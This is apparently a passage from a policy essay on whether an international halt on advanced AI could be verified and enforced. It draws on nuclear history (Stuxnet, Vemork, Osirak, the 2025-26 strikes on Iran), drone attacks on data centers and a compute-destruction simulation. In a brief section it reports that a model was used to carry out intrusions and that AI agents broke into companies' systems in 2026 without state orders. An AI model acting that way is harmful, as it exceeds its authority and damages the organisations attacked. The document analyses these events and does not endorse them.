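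The veto is a bigger weakness. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, so no country can block one alone. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another state is politically risky, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

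Vetoing an inspection would be weak evidence of guilt, because an honest government may also have secrets to protect. Suppose other states think a site has a 20 percent chance of being illegal, and that a guilty government would always block the inspection while an innocent one would do so 30 percent of the time. A veto then raises the chance of guilt to about 45 percent. That might justify more surveillance or sanctions, but it is poor grounds for an air strike.

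The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, given that every extra inspection was also a chance to spy.

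Daley expects AI to make this trade-off harsher, because better analysis lets inspectors learn more about both cheating and legitimate secrets from the same records. Researchers are developing tools that would show what chips are doing without revealing private data, but these are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty signed today would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. A complete shutdown would at least simplify the search, since any large cluster still running would be illegal.

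### How algorithmic progress shrinks the target

All these methods get weaker as developers learn to do more with less computation. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after two years a cluster of two H100s could do what 16 do now, and the draft's registration limit would have to fall accordingly. Within several more years, coalition governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

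That rate is an average, and progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues equate the transformer alone with about two years of progress. They worry that another such discovery could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments time to see the agreement becoming unstable. They also expect that AI methods other than deep learning would need much less computation, and concede that their draft agreement would not hold up if one of those methods succeeded.

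The table shows how many chips a builder would need to match in 230 days what 100,000 chips can do in that time today. The tenfold rate illustrates faster progress, and the 1.5-fold rate illustrates what research bans might achieve.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67,000 | 44,000 | 30,000 |
| Threefold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
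| Tenfold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

After a little over two years at the threefold rate, the project drops below 10,000 chips, the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. At the tenfold rate this takes one year, and at the 1.5-fold rate almost six. Research bans therefore help detection as much as better satellites would, although a secret discovery may be even harder for inspectors to detect than a secret cluster.

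More efficient chips would also reduce the power a secret project needs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual progress in algorithms, that would cut the power needed for a 140-megawatt project to about 9 megawatts in two years. An embargo could deny a holdout the newer chips, but it could not deny it the better algorithms if they leaked.

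Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that searching for hidden chips would stop working well before tracking new chips or supervising declared ones did. A coalition would therefore have its best chance of finding existing chips at the start, while a dangerous project still needed a large building.

### Missed weapons programs and false alarms

Intelligence agencies have missed nuclear facilities that were larger and more distinctive than a small data center. Syria began building a reactor in the desert around 2001, inside a structure that concealed its shape, and Israel confirmed that it was a reactor only in 2007, using photographs taken inside. In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall of some 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Technicians had installed them in an existing building after the government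 expelled inspectors in 2009. The hall is the closest parallel to a hidden training cluster, because satellite images showed the building but not what was inside.

Intelligence agencies have also had successes. American, British and French intelligence discovered Iran's enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow before it began operating, and the three countries' leaders exposed it in 2009. But a nuclear program takes years, so a country's enemies can miss it for a long time and still find it before there is a bomb. A small training run gives them much less time. If investigators had a 10 percent chance of finding a site each month, they would catch a 230-day run about 55 percent of the time and a 23-day run about 8 percent of the time.

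False alarms can be just as serious. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and had chemical and biological weapons. They had procurement records of aluminum tubes, satellite photographs of tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites, intercepted conversations about removing forbidden items, and a defector who described mobile germ laboratories. The tubes were for artillery rockets, the trucks proved nothing, and the defector had lied. Captured Iraqi records later suggested that the officers in at least one of the intercepted conversations had been trying to comply with the inspectors.

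Analysts had read four kinds of evidence with the same assumption in mind, so the four seemed to support one another. They had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and did not want to do so again. UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles in under four months. On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

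An earlier false alarm ended far better. In 1998 American analysts suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear site in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation and a promise of food aid, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found the tunnels empty. The inspection prevented a crisis because the US government accepted the result.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues from nuclear history that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. That will be difficult for anyone who believes that one undetected superintelligence project could kill everyone, because inspectors who find a building empty can't rule out that the chips are somewhere else.

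## What cyberattack and covert sabotage have achieved

A coalition that found a forbidden data center could secretly damage it instead of bombing it, so that the holdout state blamed faulty equipment or did not know whom to retaliate against. States have tried this against nuclear programs since the Second World War. Most attempts delayed the program by months, and the target state usually rebuilt with better protection.

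### Heavy water in Norway

Germany's wartime nuclear researchers needed heavy water, a rare form of water, for the reactor they were trying to build. Nearly all of it came from one plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. A British raid in November 1942 failed when both gliders crashed and the Germans killed the survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got inside, wrecked the equipment, destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water and escaped, with no deaths on either side.

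The Germans restarted heavy water production within months and guarded the plant so heavily that the Allies doubted a second raid could succeed. In November 1943 more than 140 American bombers attacked instead. Most of their bombs missed, and 21 Norwegian civilians died, but Germany decided to abandon production and ship the remaining heavy water home. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

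Kurt Diebner, a leading physicist in Germany's wartime nuclear program, later called the loss of Norwegian heavy water the main reason the Germans never got a reactor working. But German officials had already decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war, so the program would probably have failed without the sabotage. Norwegian heavy water was also an unusually good target because Germany had no other large source, yet the commando raid alone set the Germans back only months.

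### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that attacked the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, in Iran. According to press reports, the United States and Israel developed it under a program that President George W. Bush began in 2006 and Barack Obama expanded. The two governments wanted to slow enrichment while leading Iranian engineers to suspect faulty equipment. Bush also hoped it would keep Israel from bombing the site.

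International inspectors reported on the plant every few months, so outsiders can roughly follow what happened. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran had installed 8,692 by the November 2009 inspection report. In the worst-hit part of the plant, 12 of the 18 centrifuge groups were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only six were in November. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18.

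Perhaps 10 percent of Iran's centrifuges broke each year even without sabotage. If Stuxnet caused the losses, it did about a year's worth of ordinary breakage in a few months. Albright and colleagues could not prove that Stuxnet was the cause, since a bad batch of parts might have had the same effect. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems, but only in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

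The plant produced enriched uranium considerably faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than it had before, and it held that rate for months. Iran may have prioritized repairing the machines that were already enriching. Israel National News cited a Washington Post report that inspectors' surveillance video showed a feverish and apparently successful effort to replace broken parts despite sanctions.

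The plant showed signs of lasting trouble, though. After February 2010 it used more raw uranium for each kilogram it enriched, and in November Iran stopped its centrifuges for a week. Albright and Walrond (2011) found in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that output had grown to about 150 kilograms a month by the following autumn, but the number of centrifuges needed to produce it had grown faster.

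By then the malware was public. It had spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010. Security researchers around the world gave Iran free expertise and software fixes, as the political scientist Jon Lindsay pointed out in *A Cyber Disagreement*, his 2014 exchange with Lucas Kello. Iran also enlarged 12 of its 53 groups of centrifuges, apparently so that single failures would matter less, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Prepares Improved Centrifuges*.

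### The dispute over its effect

Early estimates of the delay were high. The security company Kaspersky Lab said Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* Researchers who studied the inspectors' figures found a much smaller effect. In *Cyber Attack, What Cyber Attack?*, Jones (2011) argued from the February 2011 figures that production had stayed steady. In an update that month quoted by Dawn, Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare centrifuges but had not slowed the buildup of enriched uranium.

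Barzashka went further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She considered the evidence of damage circumstantial and thought the attack might even have helped Iran, by making its engineers more careful and by leading foreign governments to relax in the belief that the program had suffered a major setback. Lindsay took a middle position in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He accepted that the attack did physical damage but thought that at best it slowed enrichment temporarily. He concluded that cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because such an attack requires so much skill and preparation.

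Albright's group and Barzashka agree on most of the numbers but use different baselines. Barzashka compared the plant's output with its earlier output and saw no setback, though she allowed that output might otherwise have grown faster. Albright's group compared the plant with the one Iran was trying to build. That is the better test of a delay, but nobody can know how fast Iran would have expanded.

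Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, estimated the setback at less than three months and thought the attack probably cost its makers far more than it cost Iran. At the 2011 production rate, a complete three-month stop would have deprived Iran of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, so the loss would have been about 5 percent of the 2013 total.

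Stuxnet may have done better at Bush's other aim, keeping Israel from bombing Natanz. Israel did not bomb it until June 2025, although nobody can show that Stuxnet was the reason. Stuxnet also did harm outside Iran. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 cyberattack that wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Albright and colleagues had worried that hostile countries might feel entitled to attack American infrastructure with modified versions of Stuxnet. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) replied that armed forces had been using cyberattacks since the 1990s. That is true, but Iran could still treat Stuxnet as a grievance.

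### Explosions and killings in Iran

Saboteurs attacked Natanz again, this time with explosives, in July 2020 and April 2021. The first blast wrecked a building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. The second destroyed the site's independent power supply and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that Iran might need at least nine months to restore production. Although the attacks were prepared in secret, most observers blamed Israel.

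Iran answered the first explosion by planning a replacement building inside a nearby mountain. Two days after the second, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet, and it later restricted inspectors' access. Iran was also bargaining with the United States over sanctions, so it was not responding only to the sabotage. But these steps hurt efforts to limit the program, because they gave Iran more dangerous material and left outsiders knowing less about what it was doing.

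Killing scientists had similar results. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* describes a data set of nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop weapons programs. The two political scientists who compiled it think such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to end it, and might make a government want the weapon more.

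Counts of the Iranian scientists killed before June 2025 range from six to ten. The best known was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of the nuclear program, who died in November 2020. Within a week, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and threatening to curtail inspections. After earlier killings, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center had warned that such attacks could at most delay a weapons program, and might provoke retaliation and make a secret program harder to monitor.

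Israel killed many more scientists in June 2025, but openly, in a war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identified 19 dead and argued that Iran would find these losses much harder to replace. Eleven of them were senior specialists with an average age of 60, and some of their knowledge may have existed nowhere else. Israel also threatened to kill anyone who took their place. Iran moved surviving scientists and their families into secure villas, according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* It had already spread its nuclear knowledge across many institutions.

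Killing researchers would be even less likely to stop AI development. Much of the relevant knowledge is public, and Scher and colleagues estimate that at least thousands of people could do the banned research. A few experts may have unpublished knowledge, but their colleagues could probably rediscover it faster than a country could train new bomb designers.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, offers a general explanation for such modest results in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argues that covert cyberattacks have to balance speed, intensity and control, and that an attacker can maximize at most two of the three. Speed is the time from starting an operation to its effect. Intensity combines how badly the operation harms each target with how many targets it reaches. Control covers both the hacked system and the consequences of tampering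 with it.

Secrecy causes the trade-off. Attackers have to study a system that someone else designed, enter it unnoticed and stay hidden until they act. Hurrying leads to mistakes, and entering more systems raises the chance that a victim will notice. Discovery usually ends the operation, since the victim can remove the malware and fix the weakness it used. Stuxnet was powerful and fairly precise, but it took about five years to develop.

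Maschmeyer tested the idea on five major Russian cyberattacks against Ukraine, where he expected Russian hackers to have unusual advantages. One of them, in December 2015, cut power to about 230,000 customers for a few hours but did little lasting harm. Another, the NotPetya malware of 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. Its makers could not direct the damage, and some of it was in Russia.

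In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that the theory leaves out several key factors. A state can improve all three qualities at once by spending more or hiring better people. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations still tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

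Few goals would be as important or urgent as stopping superintelligence. Five years is roughly eight times as long as a 230-day training run. Intelligence agencies could prepare years ahead against a data center they already knew about, but not against a secret one they discovered last month.

### Warnings from a hidden attacker

Because sabotage depends on secrecy, it also works poorly as a threat. Lindsay argued in 2014 that most cyberweapons are useless for communicating threats, because a government that reveals what it can do shows its target what to fix. By contrast, an air force can fly bombers past a border as a warning and still use them the next day.

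Hendrycks and Khoja thought anonymous sabotage could still deter, and Stuxnet offers some support for this. Albright's group thought the attack had "rattled the Iranians," who probably did not know why their centrifuges were breaking. Yet Iran kept building centrifuges. Slayton pointed out that both sides valued the nuclear program at much more than the attack cost either of them, so Iran had good reason to accept the damage and continue. A government set on building superintelligence would probably do the same.

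An attacker could sabotage a project secretly and then privately claim responsibility. That would send a clear warning, but it would also reveal that the breakdown was no accident, and the target would start looking for the cause. Claiming responsibility makes sense for a coalition that would rather negotiate than keep sabotaging, but it is a bad choice for one that has no other way to stop the project.

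### Data centers as targets

Data centers share some of the weaknesses of centrifuge halls, since both pack expensive machines into one place and depend on steady power and cooling. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, warned in April 2025 that cheap sabotage could disable a large data center for months, partly because important replacement parts come from China and take a long time to arrive.

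A power failure can break a spinning centrifuge, but a chip usually works again when the power returns. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they lose only the work done since the last copy, plus the time the site is down. They already expect frequent failures. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, yet the chips spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training.

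Frequent faults would help an attacker hide, but they also mean that a sabotaged project has staff and software ready to recover. To cause a long delay, saboteurs would have to destroy chips or equipment that the builder could not easily replace, or corrupt the work so subtly that nobody noticed for months. Corrupting the work might also leave the builder with a working model less predictable than the one it meant to train, a risk that had no equivalent at Natanz.

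The harm from losing chips depends on how easily they can be replaced. A company that can buy more may lose a few months, but a holdout under embargo may never replace them, much as Germany could not replace the heavy water from Vemork. Sabotage therefore works better in a halt that controls chip sales than in today's open competition, and it would help most against a country with few chips. China could make at least some replacements in its own factories.

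Sabotage is much less useful once training ends. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to other sites or store offline. Destroying the original data center would reduce the number of copies the owner could run but would not destroy the model. The coalition would therefore have to act before training ends, on weaker evidence.

### Developers' security against states

Public assessments suggest that AI companies would struggle to keep out a determined state. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, described five levels of protection for the files that make up a trained model. They thought the highest, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, was not yet achievable. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it did not claim that its new standard would stop states that targeted the company with new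 methods.

Both documents deal mainly with theft, which is easier than physical sabotage. Slayton noted that breaking into a computer network can be cheap, whereas damaging machinery requires knowledge of the physical plant that engineers often don't write down. An attack on a training run falls between the two in difficulty, because the product is software but the attacker would still have to understand a system that its developers keep changing.

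A holdout government might also protect its project far better than a company does. It could take the project off the internet, screen the staff and accept slower work. These measures would help, but they would not make the project safe from sabotage. Stuxnet apparently reached the control systems at Natanz even though they had no internet connection.

### Stronger AI in attack and defense

AI could speed up the slow preparation that limits covert attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to target about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Models have become much more capable since. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so without orders from any state.

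Defenders have the same tools. In August 2025, in a contest run by DARPA, an American military research agency, AI systems using weaker models than today's found 54 planted flaws in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars lean toward thinking cyberspace has historically favored attackers, but have not reached a consensus after decades of debate. Slayton considers the general question misleading, because the answer depends on who is attacking, who is defending and what the attacker wants. She attributes many successful attacks to badly managed defenses, and AI could make good management much cheaper.

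Under a halt, the balance between attack and defense would probably shift toward the holdout, because its models would keep improving while the coalition's did not, and it could use them to help protect its project. Coalition members might keep an advantage for a while because they would have many more chips to run their existing models. They would need to attack early, before the holdout's defenses surpassed their ability to attack.

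### Buying time

Sabotage can keep a project at a standstill only if it causes delay as fast as the project advances. If each successful attack delays the builder by three months, as Slayton estimated for Stuxnet, the coalition needs four successes a year. Each operation might take years to prepare, and the target would learn from every attack. Destroying irreplaceable chips would cause a longer delay, but Iran's move into the mountains shows how a government might protect its remaining chips.

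Sabotage is easier to justify when a coalition needs only a few months of delay. Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone. The commandos at Vemork killed no one, while the bombers that followed them killed 21 civilians. A hidden attack also spares the target's leaders public humiliation, which reduces the pressure on them to respond with force. These advantages shrink when the saboteurs use explosives or kill people, or when everyone knows who sent them.

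The coalition would have to use the time gained by sabotage for something more durable. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed more than 12 times as many centrifuges as Stuxnet may have broken.

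## How long air strikes delay a program

Air strikes can destroy much more than covert sabotage can, and the attacker does not have to keep them secret. Strikes on nuclear programs have mostly delayed them by months or a few years, and one seems to have started the weapons program it was supposed to prevent. No government has yet bombed a data center to stop AI development. Estimates of what such a strike would achieve rely on the nuclear cases, drone attacks against cloud computing sites in 2026, and a simulation.

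### Attacks on nuclear sites since 1942

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarized their research on every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941. They assessed the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, all by states that wanted to delay another country's bomb. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime strikes were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than 20.

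The more encouraging half of this finding rests on the only two attacks that took place in peacetime, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* shows that governments have also considered many strikes they never carried out. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear program in the 1960s. If governments mostly strike when the target looks easy, the cases on record make air strikes look more effective than they would be against a typical program.

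Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that strikes worked best when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is when they are hardest to justify. A coalition enforcing an AI halt would likewise do the most damage by bombing a data center early, before anyone could show that the project inside was dangerous.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before the reactor began operating. France, which had supplied the reactor, never rebuilt it, and ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. Many American officials concluded that without the raid, the United States would have faced a nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein in the 1991 Gulf War.

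Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid had mixed effects. Before the raid, Iraq had no dedicated weapons program. It wanted Osirak to gain the experience it would need for a reactor it might later acquire, one better suited to making plutonium and free of inspections. The raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but it also forced that program to take a slower and more difficult route, enriching uranium. Despite gross inefficiency, the program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon when the Gulf War interrupted it.

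Saddam might have started a weapons program even if Israel had left the reactor alone, perhaps during his long war with Iran. But the case against the raid does not depend on it having sped Iraq up. Inspectors had been visiting Osirak, whereas outsiders barely knew about the program that replaced it, so for ten years foreign governments could believe that bombing had solved the problem.

Syria is a better example for supporters of air strikes. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. Syria denied that the site was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up another building. There is no public evidence that it tried again, and civil war began there in 2011.

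Fuhrmann and Kreps pointed out that both countries had put their most important equipment in one place and depended on foreign suppliers. A raid could also frighten the suppliers away, as it did France. Braut-Hegghammer drew a more general lesson in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 Belfer Center brief. A country with very little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to start again. A country halfway to mastering the technology may or may not rebuild, because rebuilding costs more but its leaders now have a stronger motive. A country that can already do everything itself may rebuild quickly and decide that it needs a bomb to prevent another attack. She put Iran in the last group.

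The same distinction is useful for AI. After an attack, a holdout that bought all its chips abroad would be in Syria's position, while China, which has its own chip factories and thousands of AI researchers, would be in Iran's.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, attacking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Donald Trump said the attacks had obliterated Iran's enrichment program. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early assessment that they had set the program back by "a few months," according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025).

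The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, every one Iran had installed at its three enrichment sites (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). That is more than 20 times as many as Stuxnet may have broken. The institute also judged that the strikes had badly damaged Iran's ability to make new centrifuges.

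The largest bombing campaign ever directed at a nuclear program delayed Iran's by only about six months, judging by American intelligence estimates. Before the attacks, intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within about three to six months of deciding to. Afterward they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

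These estimates are compatible with the damage because Iran had already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. It had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By a rough calculation, 100 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could finish enriching enough for one bomb in less than two months. A hall for 100 centrifuges would be easy to hide, and the uranium fits in a few dozen canisters.

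An AI project's saved models and research methods could survive an attack in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a builder still needs a lot of computing power to finish a large training run, while Iran needed only a small fraction of its centrifuges. Still, it suggests that an attacker who estimates the delay by counting destroyed chips will overestimate it.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. Israel hit several important nuclear facilities, including a uranium-processing plant in late March, but the United States concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry. After two months of war, the intelligence estimate had not changed. Ynet reported that this was partly because few major nuclear targets remained that bombers could readily and safely destroy. The uranium was probably in tunnels too deep for American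 bombs, and officials were considering ground raids to retrieve it.

The estimates measure how fast Iran could build a bomb if it chose to. More than a year after the first attacks, it was not known to have built one, and it denies wanting one. The agencies may also have underestimated the setback, because they cannot easily measure what Iran lost when Israel killed its senior weapons scientists. Some American officials also defend the bombing on the grounds that Iran, with its air defenses in ruins, would find it harder to protect its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a bomb.

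### What inspectors can still see

Bombing has also left outsiders knowing much less about the program. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors had planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it was working or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels.

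The IAEA and Iran agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025 (IAEA, 2026), but two months later the agency was still asking Iran for an overdue report on the bombed facilities. In the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. They have been unable to account for the enriched uranium since the attacks. Iran says it has no guarantee that the United States, a member of the board, would not use inspectors' findings to choose new targets. That fear would be reasonable even if Iran had nothing to hide, though it would also be a convenient excuse for hiding something.

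The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that by July 2026 satellite images showed repairs at Parchin, a military complex, and at Pickaxe Mountain, the underground site near Natanz, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz itself. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than in any earlier year, though the images cannot show what Iran intends to put inside.

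A coalition enforcing an AI halt could lose its inspectors in the same way, and the loss would matter more. After bombing one data center, the coalition would have to find the next with satellites and spies, which work poorly against small clusters.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the second war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. These were the first wartime strikes on commercial data centers.

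The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power to the servers, and in some places the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Amazon divides its cloud service in the Emirates among three groups of buildings so that customers can keep working if one group fails, but the attack disabled two groups at once. Customers of several banks had trouble using their accounts, and some payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem lost service. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. Those with copies elsewhere could recover within days, but two months after the attack Amazon expected repairs to take several more months.

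The attack confirmed that a large data center is a fragile building. Cheap drones, which carry much less explosive than an air force's bombs, closed two sites for months. But nobody had hidden or hardened these sites, and nobody was training frontier models in them, so we can learn little from them about how a government would protect a project it expected its enemies to bomb. An AI builder whose chips survived could also move them to another building.

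A data center that trains AI can also run services for banks and hospitals, and a strike would cut those off. A state that refuses the halt could deliberately put both kinds of work in the same data center so that an attack would harm civilians more.

### A simulation of strikes on computing power

A 2026 simulation was designed to estimate how long the United States or China could delay the other's progress toward superintelligence by destroying its compute. The aim was to test the claim behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that rivals could stop each other's projects.

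In the model, a country reaches superintelligence when it can train an AI system with a set amount of "effective compute," which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The model projects each country's computing power from a published forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on who owns the largest clusters. China's share of the world total starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the model assumes tighter controls on smuggled and rented chips. A third component, borrowed from the AI Futures Project, estimates how computing power improves algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments and AI systems increasingly do the research. The strike removes some of the country's computing power, and the delay is how much later it then reaches superintelligence.

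The simulation compares three sizes of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centers or the chip factories, but not both | Bombing data centers causes little delay; bombing factories causes much more, if done early |
| Medium | Both at once | The longest delay is not much greater, but a late attack remains useful |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 percent of new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

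The most surprising result is that bombing data centers has little effect, even when the attacker destroys 90 percent of a country's compute, because computing power keeps growing. The next table shows the computing power of a hypothetical country in multiples of what it had on the day of the strike. The country's computing power doubles every year, and it keeps buying chips on its original schedule after the attack.

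| Time after the strike | Without the strike | With the strike | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 3.1 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.1 | 2 months |

The country never gets back the chips it lost, but they soon become a small share of those it would have owned without the strikes. The delays in the simulation also include the effect of experiments that researchers could not run in the meantime.

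Chip factories are better targets than data centers because they supply future compute. Fewer than a dozen factories worldwide make or package the most advanced AI chips. Destroying them would prevent more than 90 percent of new production for years. In the simulation, this delays superintelligence by up to nearly ten times as long as bombing data centers does. The advantage disappears if the attacker waits until models are obviously powerful, because by then the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs.

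In the scenarios where an attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, it never causes a delay of more than three years, even when the attacker keeps destroying new data centers. Across all the scenarios, the author suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. The United States or China would have to hit several dozen targets on the other's territory and in the chip supply chain, and each target could contain several buildings. A Chinese attack on the United States would be almost infeasible, because China would have more targets to hit than the United States would and has weaker forces overseas. Hitting the chip supply chain would also hurt China, which relies on some of the same factories for its imported and smuggled chips.

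### Pooling the surviving chips

A government under attack could also take over the country's remaining chips. In the simulation, it gives the leading AI company nine-tenths of all surviving compute and of any built later. The company stops serving customers, who had been using 37 percent of its best chips, and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

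Suppose the leading company owned 20 percent of the country's compute before the attack and used 63 percent of that for research, or about 13 percent of the national total. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and the project then gets nine-tenths of what remains, it has 9 percent of the old total, a loss of less than a third of its research compute. If the attack destroys only half, the same share gives the project 45 percent of the old total, more than three times what it had before.

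A limited attack can speed up the project it was meant to slow if it prompts the government to pool the country's chips. In the simulation's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens Washington into pooling American chips. But this slightly understates what an attack can achieve, because a government could also pool its chips without being attacked. If a country was racing hard enough to have done so already, a strike would keep much more of its effect.

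### Whether the target would keep racing

The simulation assumes that the defender stays committed and keeps spending on schedule. The author acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, since private investors and insurers would probably avoid buildings that foreign missiles might hit. A government could pay instead, but it would also be repairing the rest of its economy and perhaps fighting a war. Governments have responded differently to strikes on their nuclear programs. Syria apparently gave up, Iraq tried harder, and Iran has been digging underground. A government that believed superintelligence was its only protection would probably respond as Iraq did, so the simulation's delay estimates are most credible for the governments that a coalition would fear most.

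The growth assumption matters just as much. If computing power grew by only 20 percent a year, a country that lost 90 percent of it would need about three and a half years to recover, instead of 11 months in the doubling example. Shortages of electricity or money might slow growth, and a halt would slow it deliberately, since the coalition would control chip sales. The simulation describes two superpowers in open competition with no agreement, so its pessimistic results about bombing data centers do not directly apply to enforcing a halt.

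Its three-year maximum for late strikes depends on another disputed assumption, that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that better algorithms quickly make up for missing chips. If progress still depends on large experiments, the same attack would delay the program longer.

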